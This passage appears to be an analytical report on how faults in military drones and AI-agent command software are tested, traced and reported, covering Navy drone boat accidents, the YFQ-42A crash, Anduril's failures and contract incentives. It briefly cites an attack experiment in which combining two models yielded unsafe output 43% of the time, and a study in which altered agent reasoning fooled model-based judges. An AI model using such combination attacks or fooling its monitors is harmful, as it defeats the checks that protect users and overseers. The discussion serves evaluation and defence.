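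A fix is much easier to trust when engineers know how the fault arose. If they find that one program sent the rudder angle in degrees and another read it in radians, the mismatch explains both the fault and why correcting the units removes it, and a few runs are enough to confirm the fix. General Atomics gave this kind of explanation for its YFQ-42A crash, saying that the autopilot had miscalculated weight and centre of gravity. The company can check that calculation directly without flying 149 times.

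Retraining a model can change millions of numbers in it at once. Usually nobody can point to the change that stopped the boat from turning left, so the evidence that the fix worked comes mostly from counting how often the fault recurs in test runs. The new model may also make mistakes where the old one made none. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want a strict record of which version is where (configuration control) and periodic retesting of models that change after deployment.

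### Parts from several companies

A fault can also appear only when two products that each work as specified are combined. Suppose a boat builder programs a boat to hold its last throttle setting for three seconds when it loses its command link, so that it doesn't stall in surf. The autonomy software supplier expects the boat to cut its throttle immediately. Each company tests its own product and finds nothing wrong, but when the link drops near a pier, the boat keeps going for three seconds.

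Neither company can reproduce this on its own test bench, and both can truthfully report that their component performed as specified. To find the cause, someone has to compare the two companies' logs, which they may not want to share if they are rivals or just cautious. The logs' clocks also have to agree, because if one is half a second off, a command can appear to come after the movement it caused.

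The Pentagon has divided the purchase of some of its drone fleets in this way. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them. Defense Daily's *DIU Announces Awardees For Replicator Command And Control, And Autonomous Teaming* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit gave software contracts to seven companies, four for command and control and the others for getting drones to work together. L3Harris (2024) announced that the unit had selected it to build a prototype that could operate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once. Buying this way lets the government replace one supplier without replacing the fleet, but it also creates more connections between products where a fault can occur.

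### The Navy's drone boats

The capsizing and the collision off California in the summer of 2025 are the best public example of this problem, although the public record is thin. At about 3.28 p.m. on 23 June, the drone boat under tow in Channel Islands Harbor capsized the support boat, and the Navy asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol to help rescue the captain. Sources told DefenseScoop that the drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot speedboat built by BlackSea. The Navy declined to confirm this, and BlackSea acknowledged the reporter's inquiry but didn't answer it.

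The Navy's only public explanation, that the boat received an "inadvertent command", fits several causes. An operator may have pressed the wrong control, perhaps because of a badly designed screen. The control software may have stored an earlier command and sent it when a link came back, or a command meant for another boat may have reached this one. Either of these would be a software fault, possibly in different companies' products. An investigator could distinguish the three causes by comparing the control station's record of commands sent with the boat's record of commands received, but the Navy has published neither.

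The collision followed in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. The Maritime Executive reported that the video shows the moving boat hitting a wave just before the impact and appearing to continue on its course afterwards. Reuters verified the footage partly by the name on the hull, GARC-096.

At least two things went wrong. One boat stopped when it shouldn't have, and the other failed to avoid it. Reuters did not report why the GARC failed to avoid the stalled boat, or whether it was steering itself. If it was, its software may have missed a stationary boat in plain view, or it may have relied on position messages that the stalled boat had stopped sending. If a person was steering, the failure was of a quite different kind. In either case, somebody let a fast boat run while colleagues were still working on the stalled one, which raises a question about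 range procedure.

The account of software failures mixed with human error comes from a single anonymous person and covers both accidents together. The communication breakdowns it describes sound like a fault where two companies' products connect, but it doesn't identify which message failed or which company was responsible. Nobody has publicly blamed a trained model. On present evidence, these were failures of software, communications and procedure.

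The reported pause in L3Harris's contract does not establish that its software caused either accident. The pause was indefinite, according to TRT World, but Reuters did not report whether the company's software was running on the boats in either accident. A customer may also pause a contract to investigate before blaming anyone. It is also unclear whether the paused contract is the one L3Harris announced in 2024.

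None of the organisations involved explained the accidents to Reuters. L3Harris referred questions about its contract to the Defense Innovation Unit, which declined to comment. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about the cause and described its testing as a "competitive and iterative approach". Saronic and BlackSea compete for the same orders, so each has a commercial reason not to disclose even a small part in a shared failure.

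In April, two months before the capsizing, the Navy office that buys these boats publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward". The demonstration may well have been a real success, but software with a fault that appears in 2% of runs would probably also get through a handful of runs without failing. Four people told Reuters that by August the office was under review because of a series of setbacks and might close. The Navy had already dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after the Navy's inspector general substantiated a complaint against him, but nothing in the Reuters report connects his dismissal to the accidents.

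No official cause of either accident appears to have become public since then, nor does the fate of the L3Harris contract. The boats have since been used in the conflict with Iran. In March 2026, *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reported the first US confirmation that it was using such vessels in an active conflict. A Pentagon spokesperson said that GARCs had spent more than 450 hours under way on patrol and covered over 2,200 nautical miles.

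That is an average of about five knots. The hours are good evidence that the boat can patrol slowly for a long time, but not much evidence of how it handles fast runs close to other drones, which is what went wrong in California. The spokesperson did not say how many failures occurred in those hours. Even with no collisions, 450 hours would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision rate higher than about one every 150 hours. Jeans also cites a source briefed on another failed test in the Middle East, which left one GARC inoperable. The spokesperson declined to comment on testing setbacks.

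Production has continued. BlackSea says it has delivered more than 350 GARCs and that they have run for tens of thousands of hours in all (Baird Maritime, *Another US drone firm launches two new USV designs*). The hours figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many of those hours came after any fix for the 2025 problems. In July 2026 the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). By September it was also ordering larger vessels. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* (Trevithick, 2026) described the order as an important step in an area where the Navy had persistently struggled.

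### AI agents in command software

Command software built from AI agents is harder to investigate than a drone boat, which people can see turn the wrong way. An AI agent here is a program built around a large AI model. It receives a goal, breaks it into steps, consults databases or other tools, and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its chief AI office leads the project in partnership with several regional commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents will continuously scan intelligence feeds and operational networks and give commanders targeting options, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The Pentagon's announcement states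 that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the lead office took that new name in November and that existing programmes continue.

The announcement also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues use that promise as their opening example and ask how much confidence existing tests could justify in such systems. They do not assess Agent Network itself.

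Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of going wrong at each, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one wrong step. That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but each step uses the results of earlier ones. An early mistake can send the agent to a different database, where it finds different reports and reaches a different recommendation. Two staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans without either staff having made an error.

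Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by defence ministries and testing bodies in the US, the UK and NATO. They looked for what each practice assumes about the test article. They found eight assumptions and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers normally assume | Why an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent builds its own sequences of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
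| They can specify the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to consult while it is running |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early variation affects later steps, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Accumulated memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
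| The objective stays fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
| Results for the components are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other text written during the run, so there is no fixed interface to test |
| An operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time, to step in | Speed, opacity and delegation between agents leave the operator with less of both |

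In one example, an AI agent proposes two moves. It would send a maintenance unit to a different support area and, an hour before the main attack starts, move the unit screening that attack. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test one and conclude that the other was probably fine.

The fifth row matters most for tracing a fault. An agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and passes it from one watch to the next may also pass on its own guesses without marking them as guesses. If the picture turns out to be wrong on Thursday, an engineer who starts a fresh copy of the same software version on Friday will probably not see the error, because the fresh copy lacks Wednesday's guesses.

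Testing the parts separately can miss serious problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment was a deliberate attack on a different kind of system, so its figures don't carry over to command software. But it shows that safe components don't guarantee a safe combination. They also cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that in seven, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. An engineer trying to confirm a fix in such a system could easily mistake a lucky batch of runs for an improvement.

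Richard and colleagues don't conclude that testing is useless. They think the documented methods can't support a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably in service, but they set out ten narrower claims for an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They single out four as recoverable if the methods mature:

- The agent is suitable for a stated role in a stated setting, such as summarising reports for a watch officer.
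- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine.
- A separate check blocks specified dangerous actions before they take effect.
- The variation between repeated runs stays within a range that testers have measured.

The other six are about tracing a change in behaviour to its source, correcting wrong information everywhere it has spread, and understanding how groups of agents behave together.

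Methods for checking long sequences of an AI agent's steps still need to improve considerably. One method is to have another language model judge the steps. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with human experts, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploration and sorting cases than to certification.

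A detailed log can show which memories and tools an agent used before it went wrong, but not which of them caused the error. Investigators can narrow down the cause by changing only the contents of the agent's memory and comparing the results with those of an agent that has no memory. To do this in a deployed system, they need to know where each item in the memory came from, and developers rarely record that.

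The review has weaknesses too. Its evidence about testing comes from public documents, so classified programmes or unwritten practice on test ranges may already fill some of the gaps. The researchers found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts. Most importantly, they ran no tests, and inferred the weaknesses in testing by comparing the assumptions behind tests with what agents do. Their argument that these assumptions no longer hold is persuasive, but the review can't show how many real faults testers miss as a result.

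It also excludes conventional machine learning, so its findings don't apply directly to something like a drone boat's vision model. It lists human supervision among the weakened assumptions but leaves open how to test whether an operator can really intervene, which is the safeguard the Pentagon's statement about Agent Network depends on.

Because testing can't remove all uncertainty, Richard and colleagues want test evidence to come with conditions under which it expires, and they want someone to be responsible for what remains unknown. For example, if a new agent joined the system, the earlier results for the whole group would no longer count until testers had examined the new combination.

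## When frequent test failures improve a system

Several of the newer defence companies test as often as they can, expect things to break, and don't apologise when they do. They argue that a company with very few failures is probably testing too gently. This is a good argument as long as the failures lead to repairs, but a company can also use it to excuse a crash from which it learned nothing.

### The argument for failing early

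Anduril has made the most public case that frequent test failures improve a system. In November 2025, after Reuters asked about failed drone tests, the company published an essay, *How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built*, according to the newsletter Defense Tech Signals. Defence Industry Europe reports that the essay says "we do fail … a lot" and that more than 200 engineers at six sites run the company's tests. The essay adds that a single setback "might look bad, like a Starship blowing up on launch". SpaceX has developed Starship, a giant rocket, by launching prototypes and studying the explosions.

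Part of the argument for accepting frequent test failures is that losing a prototype can cost less than the analysis needed to prevent the loss. Suppose ten engineers would need two months to work out on paper whether a $200,000 drone can survive a hard launch. Their time would probably cost more than the drone, so the company might as well launch it and see. The launch may also reveal problems that nobody thought to analyse. This reasoning doesn't apply to a $100 million aircraft with a pilot on board.

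Faults are also easier to fix when testers find them early. When a company has three prototypes, an engineer can replace a bad bracket on all of them in an afternoon. After the factory has delivered 300 drones to units in several countries, somebody has to track down each one, and the crews may already have learned to work around the fault.

After General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A in April 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying fighters for the Air Force, said that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* also quotes him describing the programme as one that learns even from "failing forward".

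Some rough numbers support him. The Air Force wants more than 150 of these uncrewed jets. Suppose a fault crashes one flight in 50. In testing, it destroys one aircraft and the programme stops to investigate. If nobody notices the fault until 150 jets are in service and each flies once a day, it will destroy about three on the first day, possibly during a war.

The Daily Wire defends Anduril with examples from the Cold War. The Thor missile exploded just above its launch pad in 1957, and its problems informed the design of the much more successful Minuteman. The CIA's CORONA spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned any film. Early Sidewinder missiles regularly missed, and prototypes of the Tomahawk cruise missile crashed repeatedly during demonstrations.

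People remember these examples because the weapons eventually worked. A programme that failed 12 times and never produced a working weapon wouldn't be on the list. So the examples show that repeated failure can lead to a good weapon, but not how often it does or what the successful programmes did differently.

### How reliability grows

Reliability engineers describe improvement during testing with a power law, often called the Crow-AMSAA model. The expected number of failures after t hours of testing is

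N(t) = λt^β

where λ sets how often the system fails at the start and β describes how the failure rate changes as testing continues. Differentiating N(t) gives the current failure rate, λβt^(β−1) failures per hour. The current mean time between failures is one divided by that rate, or 1/(λβt^(β−1)).

For an invented drone with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the formula gives these figures:

| Hours of testing | Expected failures so far | Current hours between failures |
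|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 133 |

This drone fails about 32 times in its first 1,000 hours, but by the end of that period it is about 2.5 times as reliable as it was after 100 hours. A journalist could therefore publish a long, accurate list of failures for a drone that was improving. Anduril is right that a count of failures alone is poor evidence against a product.

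The average also understates the drone's current reliability, because it still counts failures whose causes engineers have fixed. Dividing 1,000 hours by 32 failures gives about 31 hours between failures, but the latest version of the drone would fail only once every 53 hours.

Managers can also use the model to plan testing. If the contract requires 45 hours between failures, this drone should reach that level after about 670 hours of testing and 25 failures, so a manager who cancels the programme at the tenth failure may be ending one that is on track. But each improvement takes longer than the last, and doubling the time between failures requires nearly six times as many total test hours.

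If β is 1, the system isn't improving, and the time between failures stays at 1/λ, which is two hours for this λ. If β is above 1, the system is getting worse, perhaps because parts are wearing out or because each software fix introduces new faults.

β is therefore the measure to check for improvement, but estimating it well takes a fair number of failures. Suppose a drone has failed eight times in 100 hours, and the timing of the failures gives a best estimate of 0.6 for β. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 1.1, so the drone may not be improving at all. With 32 failures and the same best estimate, the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 0.8, which is good evidence of growth. Frequent failures therefore have a statistical advantage: they show sooner whether the repairs are working.

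Anduril's essay also cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" now is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. This is a different argument, because it accepts some failures in combat as well as in tests. By the same formula, the drone in the table would fly a three-hour mission without a failure about 87% of the time after 100 hours of testing, and about 94% of the time after 1,000. An army under attack might reasonably take the drone at 87% instead of waiting for another 900 hours of flying, though this would be less reasonable if the failures included attacks on its own side.

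The model is limited by its assumptions that test conditions stay much the same and that improvement is gradual. A drone that becomes very reliable over a quiet Texan range may start near the beginning of a new reliability curve when somebody jams its navigation. Retraining an AI system can also change it so much that the old failure times no longer describe the new version.

### What has to happen between tests

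The formula only describes improvement. β is below 1 when people find and remove faults faster than they add new ones. To do that, they have to log the failures, analyse the data before the next test and verify the fixes.

Poor logging does more harm than leaving some faults in place. It can also make a stagnant system look as if it is improving. Suppose a drone fails once every 10 hours throughout testing. The crew logs every failure in the first 100 hours, then gets tired of the paperwork and logs every second one. The logged time between failures doubles to 20 hours, and an engineer who fits the power law to the log will wrongly conclude that reliability is improving.

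Stopping to analyse failures leaves less time for testing but can still produce a more reliable system. Suppose two teams each have a drone that, after 100 hours of testing, fails about every 21 hours. The first team investigates every failure and keeps β at 0.6, where a lower β means that reliability improves faster with testing. By the end of the year it has flown 400 hours in total, and its drone fails about every 37 hours. The second team flies 1,000 hours in total but analyses so little of the data that its β rises to 0.9 after the first 100 hours. Its drone ends the year failing about every 26 hours.

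Engineers must analyse a failure before running any test that could repeat it or whose design depends on the findings. Otherwise the team may crash a second drone to learn what the first one's data would have shown. A radio test can still go ahead while somebody examines a wing. Measuring a rare fault can also take dozens of similar runs, and there may be no reason to interrupt them to study each file.

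Verification matters because, as with the "already fixed" failures at a scoring conference, an untested repair can improve the figures without improving the drone.

The formula leaves out danger to people, so a frozen display and a capsized support boat each count as one failure. A programme that accepts frequent failures therefore needs a separate condition that nobody should face undue risk. Some risk is unavoidable in weapons testing, but it becomes undue when a safer test would have revealed the same fault, or when it falls on people who haven't accepted it, such as the crew of a passing fishing boat.

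### The YFQ-42A crash and its aftermath

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a desert airport owned by General Atomics, which stopped flying the type but continued ground tests. A joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and "technical authorities" whom the company did not name endorsed the change. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that flights resumed on 20 May.

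Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the jet has two layers of autonomy software. Flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, handles basic flying. Mission autonomy software, the "AI pilot", turns a human operator's general directions into manoeuvres for the flight software to carry out. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing the mission software, and neither the jet's manufacturer nor the Air Force has blamed it for the crash.

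Trimble describes the new autopilot as a non-linear inversion design. This kind of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft, including its weight, to work backwards from the desired movement to the control settings that will produce it. The autopilot also has to limit its commands so that a sharp turn doesn't overstress the airframe, and those limits change with speed. Alexander, the company's president, said this part "gets really complicated".

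The public record suggests that this programme met the requirements of a fail-often approach. The loss of a jet was too obvious to go unrecorded. The engineers analysed the failure before the next flight, and if the company's account is right, people with the authority to reject the fix reviewed it. The aircraft had no crew and came down where it hurt nobody.

Helfrich's conclusion goes further than the evidence. He said the programme had "pushed the envelope", meaning that it had flown near the limits of what the aircraft could do. The new autopilot was ambitious, but the jet crashed soon after take-off, a part of every flight, because of an error about its own weight and balance. A simulation with varied weights might have found that error without destroying anything. Alexander told Trimble, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." Without an explanation of how the error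 got through the company's checks, outsiders can't tell whether the crash was a reasonable risk of working quickly or the result of skipping a cheap test.

It is also hard to think of a result that Helfrich would not have described as validating the approach, since a year without crashes would presumably have counted as validation too.

The Air Force could tolerate the pause more easily because it had a second aircraft. In the week of the crash, airmen from its Experimental Operations Unit, who were not engineers or test pilots, flew Anduril's competing YFQ-44A, known as Fury, from Edwards Air Force Base. Helfrich said that, because of this arrangement, the wider programme "never missed a beat". The six weeks on the ground were a more serious setback for General Atomics, which was competing with Anduril for production orders.

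General Atomics kept its place in the programme after the crash. In June, about four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force gave contracts to both General Atomics and Anduril (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) calls the June awards production contracts. Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command’s EOU* says that both aircraft were to continue into engineering and manufacturing development, when a company completes a design and prepares to build it in quantity. Both descriptions may be right, but the award doesn't prove that development was over.

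In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Fury had fired one from under its wing in July. A missile launch changes an aircraft's weight and balance almost instantly, so the November shot probably exercised, to some extent, the calculation that went wrong in April. But DefenseScoop doesn't describe the shot as a test of the fix, and a General Atomics spokesperson declined to discuss lessons from it. The Air Force planned to fly both aircraft in an exercise in December and promised only "limited details" afterwards.

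All this is good evidence that the jet could still fly and had gained new abilities, but it doesn't measure reliability growth. Nobody can estimate β from a single crash. One crash in the new autopilot's 43 or so flights is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 12% per flight. For a better estimate, outsiders would need the number of flights since May and a list of the smaller failures, and neither is public.

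### Anduril's failures in 2025

The reports about Anduril in late November 2025 grouped very different faults together, which made them look more like a pattern than they may have been.

The two Altius crashes at Eglin in Florida are the best-documented failures, because Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* relied on an Air Force test summary. The first aircraft, which nosedived, was meant to show that it could fly and conduct surveillance after release from a military plane. The summary, as Reuters reports it, gives no cause for either crash. Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place and declined to say more.

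Anduril's essay mentions a different Altius fault, which engineers found during routine checks at a separate site. A software problem made the launch tube recoil in a way that could be dangerous. The company paused the demonstration and fixed the fault, and the drone flew successfully two days later. It isn't clear whether this was part of the same trial as the crashes. If it was, the essay describes a well-handled near miss but doesn't explain the nosedive.

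The essay also confirms that several uncrewed boats had to be towed back to shore because of a software fault. Anduril says that it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large trials combining many companies' products are the right place for such problems to appear. According to machine-written summaries in the OECD monitor, which draw on Asian press reports, the Navy warned of extreme risk and possible loss of life if the problems were not corrected. That evidence is third-hand, and the Navy document itself would be much better. But several boats drifting without control could plainly endanger other vessels.

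The Ghost X, a small surveillance helicopter, spun out of control and landed hard near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril told Reuters that a rotor problem was the cause and had since been fixed.

The Wall Street Journal reported both Fury's engine damage and the fire from Anvil, Anduril's drone for intercepting other drones. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, called the fire an absurd example. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he said that it covered 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a US Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. His point that range fires are common is reasonable. The percentage is less helpful because readers can't work out the fire's size without knowing the size of the site, and neither figure explains why the fire started.

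| System | What happened | Likely kind of fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boats | Several needed a tow to shore | Software | Anduril's essay |
| Altius at Eglin | One nosedived and another spiralled down | Unknown | Air Force summary, through Reuters |
| Altius launch tube | It recoiled dangerously during checks | Software, with a mechanical effect | Anduril's essay |
| Ghost X | It spun and fell near soldiers | Hardware, a rotor | Anduril, through Reuters |
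| Fury | A ground run damaged the engine | Hardware, perhaps procedure | The Daily Upside for the damage, The Daily Wire for the nail |
| Anvil | It started a fire on a test range | Unknown | Wall Street Journal, through later summaries |

None of these accounts traces a failure to a trained model. The problem with the boats comes closest to what most people mean by an AI failure, but Anduril says only that the fault was in the software.

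Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. If the two Eglin crashes were the only ones in that time, the crash rate would be about one every 1,000 hours, which would be impressive for an experimental drone. With 40 crashes, the rate would be one every 50 hours. Prior gave no results for the 2,000 hours, and Reuters couldn't determine how many flights had failed.

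The company also suspects its rivals of passing bad news to reporters. The essay says that the stories repeat the same errors "almost as if they stem from common sourcing". Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, was more direct in an interview, saying that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty" (Albergotti, 2025, *Anduril CEO*). The suspicion could be right, since competitors have an obvious motive, but Anduril hasn't published evidence for it. The Eglin account comes from the Air Force's own summary, so what it reports about the two crashes doesn't depend on who leaked it.

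Some evidence suggests that Anduril repairs what breaks. The company says it found the cause of the Ghost X spin and validated a fix, and that soldiers then flew the aircraft successfully in the exercise. It also says 13 Army units flew the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours over the following months and the rest of the past year. An Army spokesperson told Reuters that the drone had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold. This is more persuasive than Anduril's claim that a brigade with Ghost X "performed 300 percent more effectively", because the spokesperson represents an independent user and named both a strength and a weakness. Anduril's figure doesn't show how often the drone failed.

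The earlier Ghost supports the argument for frequent failure less clearly. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine, where they failed because of Russian jamming and the terrain, and four people told Reuters that this frustrated the soldiers who used them. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. Anduril then redesigned the drone, and it says the Ghost X met new standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of resistance to jamming. If the company's account is right, the redesign was a real improvement. But the failures that led to it happened in a war, so Ukrainian soldiers bore the operational risk that testing is supposed to reduce. Test ranges in 2022 may not have been able to reproduce Russian jamming well enough to prevent this.

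Anduril has sometimes shown its failures voluntarily. In November 2025 it posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing, with the words "developmental learnings". Albergotti thought Anduril was doing very well if the main complaint was that its products sometimes failed in tests. That is fair for any single crash, but it leaves open whether the company's engineers have enough time to learn from each one.

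### Testing faster than the data

Some people who worked at Anduril doubt that frequent test failures improve a system. In March 2026, WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* described interviews with 37 current and former employees and contractors. One former worker said that the company tested Altius constantly, in a makeshift room at the Atlanta factory, on a Georgia farm and in the Texas desert. Sometimes the next experiment began before anyone had processed the data from the last one. The worker said the engineers were frustrated because "they can't even learn from the test or take a breath".

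If that was common, it is the most serious criticism of Anduril's testing, because the programme was suffering failures without benefiting from them. But this is one person's account of one product, and the article doesn't report how often it happened or whether the delays led to a repeated crash.

Some support comes from an advertisement by Nominal, which sells Anduril software for analysing tests. Nominal says Anduril's data used to be scattered across dozens of separate systems, and engineers exported files by hand or sent each other screenshots. "Test tempo accelerated but the ability to run analysis did not," Nominal writes. It claims that its product cut review time from five or six hours to almost nothing, and that more than 300 people at Anduril use it.

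A supplier has an incentive to make the old situation look bad, but an Anduril employee endorses the product on the same page, which suggests that the company didn't find the description outrageous. A six-hour review is a problem for a team that flies three times a day, but not for one that flies once a week. The page gives no date for the change, so it is unclear whether the Altius team had the software when the former worker was there. Faster charts also help only if somebody has time to look at them and authority to delay the next flight.

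WIRED's interviews also raise doubts about whether people felt free to report problems. Workers in Atlanta and at the rocket-motor factory in McHenry, Mississippi, described a change in mood after Anduril put a new executive in charge of drones. One person said it became "difficult to provide management with negative feedback without fear of retaliation", and another confirmed this. Dozens of people, including several leading engineers, left the Atlanta site soon after the executive arrived. Such departures can themselves set back testing, because the people who remember an old fault may be the only ones who recognise it when it returns.

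Fear could lead engineers to stop recording minor failures, which would improve the reliability figures and be difficult to see from outside. WIRED does not report that anyone left an Altius failure out of a log.

Anduril declined to answer WIRED's questions about individual incidents. Prior said that some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading, and that the reporting had "relied heavily on former employees while excluding the company's perspective". The company could have given its perspective by answering the questions. Its objection about former employees has some force, since Anduril employs more than 7,500 people and those who left unhappy are more likely to talk to a journalist. But the people who did talk said they stayed anonymous because of non-disclosure agreements and fear of retaliation, and the same concerns may have kept others silent.

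The interviewees also disagreed about whether the problems showed dysfunction or were ordinary for a company growing this fast. Anthony Di Stasio, a former Pentagon official who had overseen a grant to the Mississippi factory, called them "normal growing pains". Luckey later dismissed some of the article as "whining about … inane stuff", and Trae Stephens, the company's chairman, said that Anduril was "fixing problems as we find them", according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026).

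Much of WIRED's article concerns the making of rocket motors, which involves no AI, but an accident at Anduril's Mississippi site shows a limit of the argument for failing often. In early 2025, an igniter misfired and burned an engineer's hand. His team had not done a job safety analysis or required a safety shield, and his gloves weren't rated for fire. Three people said investigators had told staff that schedule pressure may have contributed, although one of the three disputed that it was a significant cause. Anduril then introduced better gloves, among other changes, but it could have found that the old ones were unsuitable by checking their rating beforehand.

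Frequent test failures are most useful when each one leaves the team able to run the next test. In late June 2026, a rocket motor exploded on the site's test stand. It hurt nobody, and most of the damage was to the stand. Matt Grimm, the chief operating officer, posted photographs of the charred equipment and presented the explosion as a routine part of development. Three people familiar with the work told WIRED that they couldn't remember another test there ending in an explosion in recent years. Grimm expected to resume testing within weeks, while one source thought rebuilding could take up to two months. Either way, the site could not gather more test data on that stand until it was repaired.

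Anduril could settle much of the argument about Altius by listing the flight hours before each failure and the date of each fix. With a few dozen failures, an analyst could estimate whether β is below 1. The company has good reason not to publish the list, since Russia and China would read it too, but it could give the list to the Air Force and let the operational test office check the calculations.

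## Contracts, funding and deadlines that reward good news

Whether a company tells its customer about a fault found in a trial depends partly on who will pay for the repair and the delay. Suppose engineers discover that a drone sometimes loses its target in the last seconds of a dive, and the repair will take two months and cost $3 million. Depending on the contract, reporting the fault could cost the company almost nothing or bankrupt it.

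### Who pays for the repair

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. If the fee is fixed, the government pays the $3 million and the company keeps its fee, so the company has little financial reason to hide the fault. With an incentive fee, however, the company might lose 20 cents for every dollar it spends over the target, or $600,000 here. With an award fee, officials grade the company's performance, and a company that expects a lower grade for bad news may delay reporting it.

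But cost-plus contracts also give the company little reason to prevent faults. Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, told Congress that older contractors like weapons that are hard to build, partly because the extra costs "simply get charged to the government on cost-plus contracts". Brose is chief strategy officer of Anduril, which competes with those contractors, but he is right about how the contracts work.

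Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives the agreed price whatever the work costs, so the $3 million comes out of its profit. The company has a strong reason to find the fault early, because correcting it later in 300 delivered drones at $20,000 each would cost another $6 million. Managers therefore have reason to want their own engineers to tell them about the fault, but much less reason to tell the customer. A company that expects to fix the drone before delivery gains little by disclosing the fault, and one that can't afford the repair may hope the drone passes inspection anyway.

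In standard US fixed-price contracts, the government's acceptance of a product is generally final except for hidden defects, fraud and mistakes so gross that they amount to fraud. A company that conceals a known fault can therefore still be held liable after acceptance, but usually only if the government finds out. A warranty works better, because the company pays for the repair whether or not anyone can prove what it knew.

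Many newer companies work under prototype agreements, which US law calls "other transactions" and exempts from most ordinary buying rules. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a default choice for software development, according to the Department of Defense. The government typically pays when the company reaches a milestone, such as a first flight or a successful demonstration. Suppose a startup spends $2 million a month, has $5 million in the bank and expects a milestone payment in two months. If it reports the diving fault and the payment is delayed, it will run out of money in the third month.

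The wording of a milestone can affect whether a company has a reason to report failures. A company paid for a successful strike earns nothing from a failed flight, but one paid for ten flights in agreed conditions, with complete data from each, must report any failures to earn the money. The final milestone may still be worth much more than its own payment, because the government can often award a production contract after a successful prototype without a new competition. The Pentagon's acquisition strategy describes large production contracts as "a primary incentive" for companies to invest.

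Competitions that eliminate bidders can make it expensive to report even a small fault. If a production order would bring $100 million in profit, and reporting the fault lowers a bidder's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the report costs $10 million in expected profit, over three times the cost of the repair. If every bidder reported its faults, none might lose ground, but each has to worry about being the only one to do so. Trials on a government range reduce that worry because officials see everyone's failures. General Atomics kept its place in the Air Force's fighter programme after its crash, which is encouraging, although the loss of a jet would have been almost impossible to hide.

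Private investors pay for shares according to the sales they expect, so a fault can hurt a company before it loses any contracts. Mathews (2025) reports in *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* that the propeller of a Shield AI drone cut off the ends of a serviceman's fingers during a Navy test in 2024. The model was grounded for two weeks, and the company says that many customers delayed purchases. Its revenue for 2025 was about $300 million, $100 million below its target, and it blamed the accident for the whole shortfall. It still planned to grow by 70% to 100% a year.

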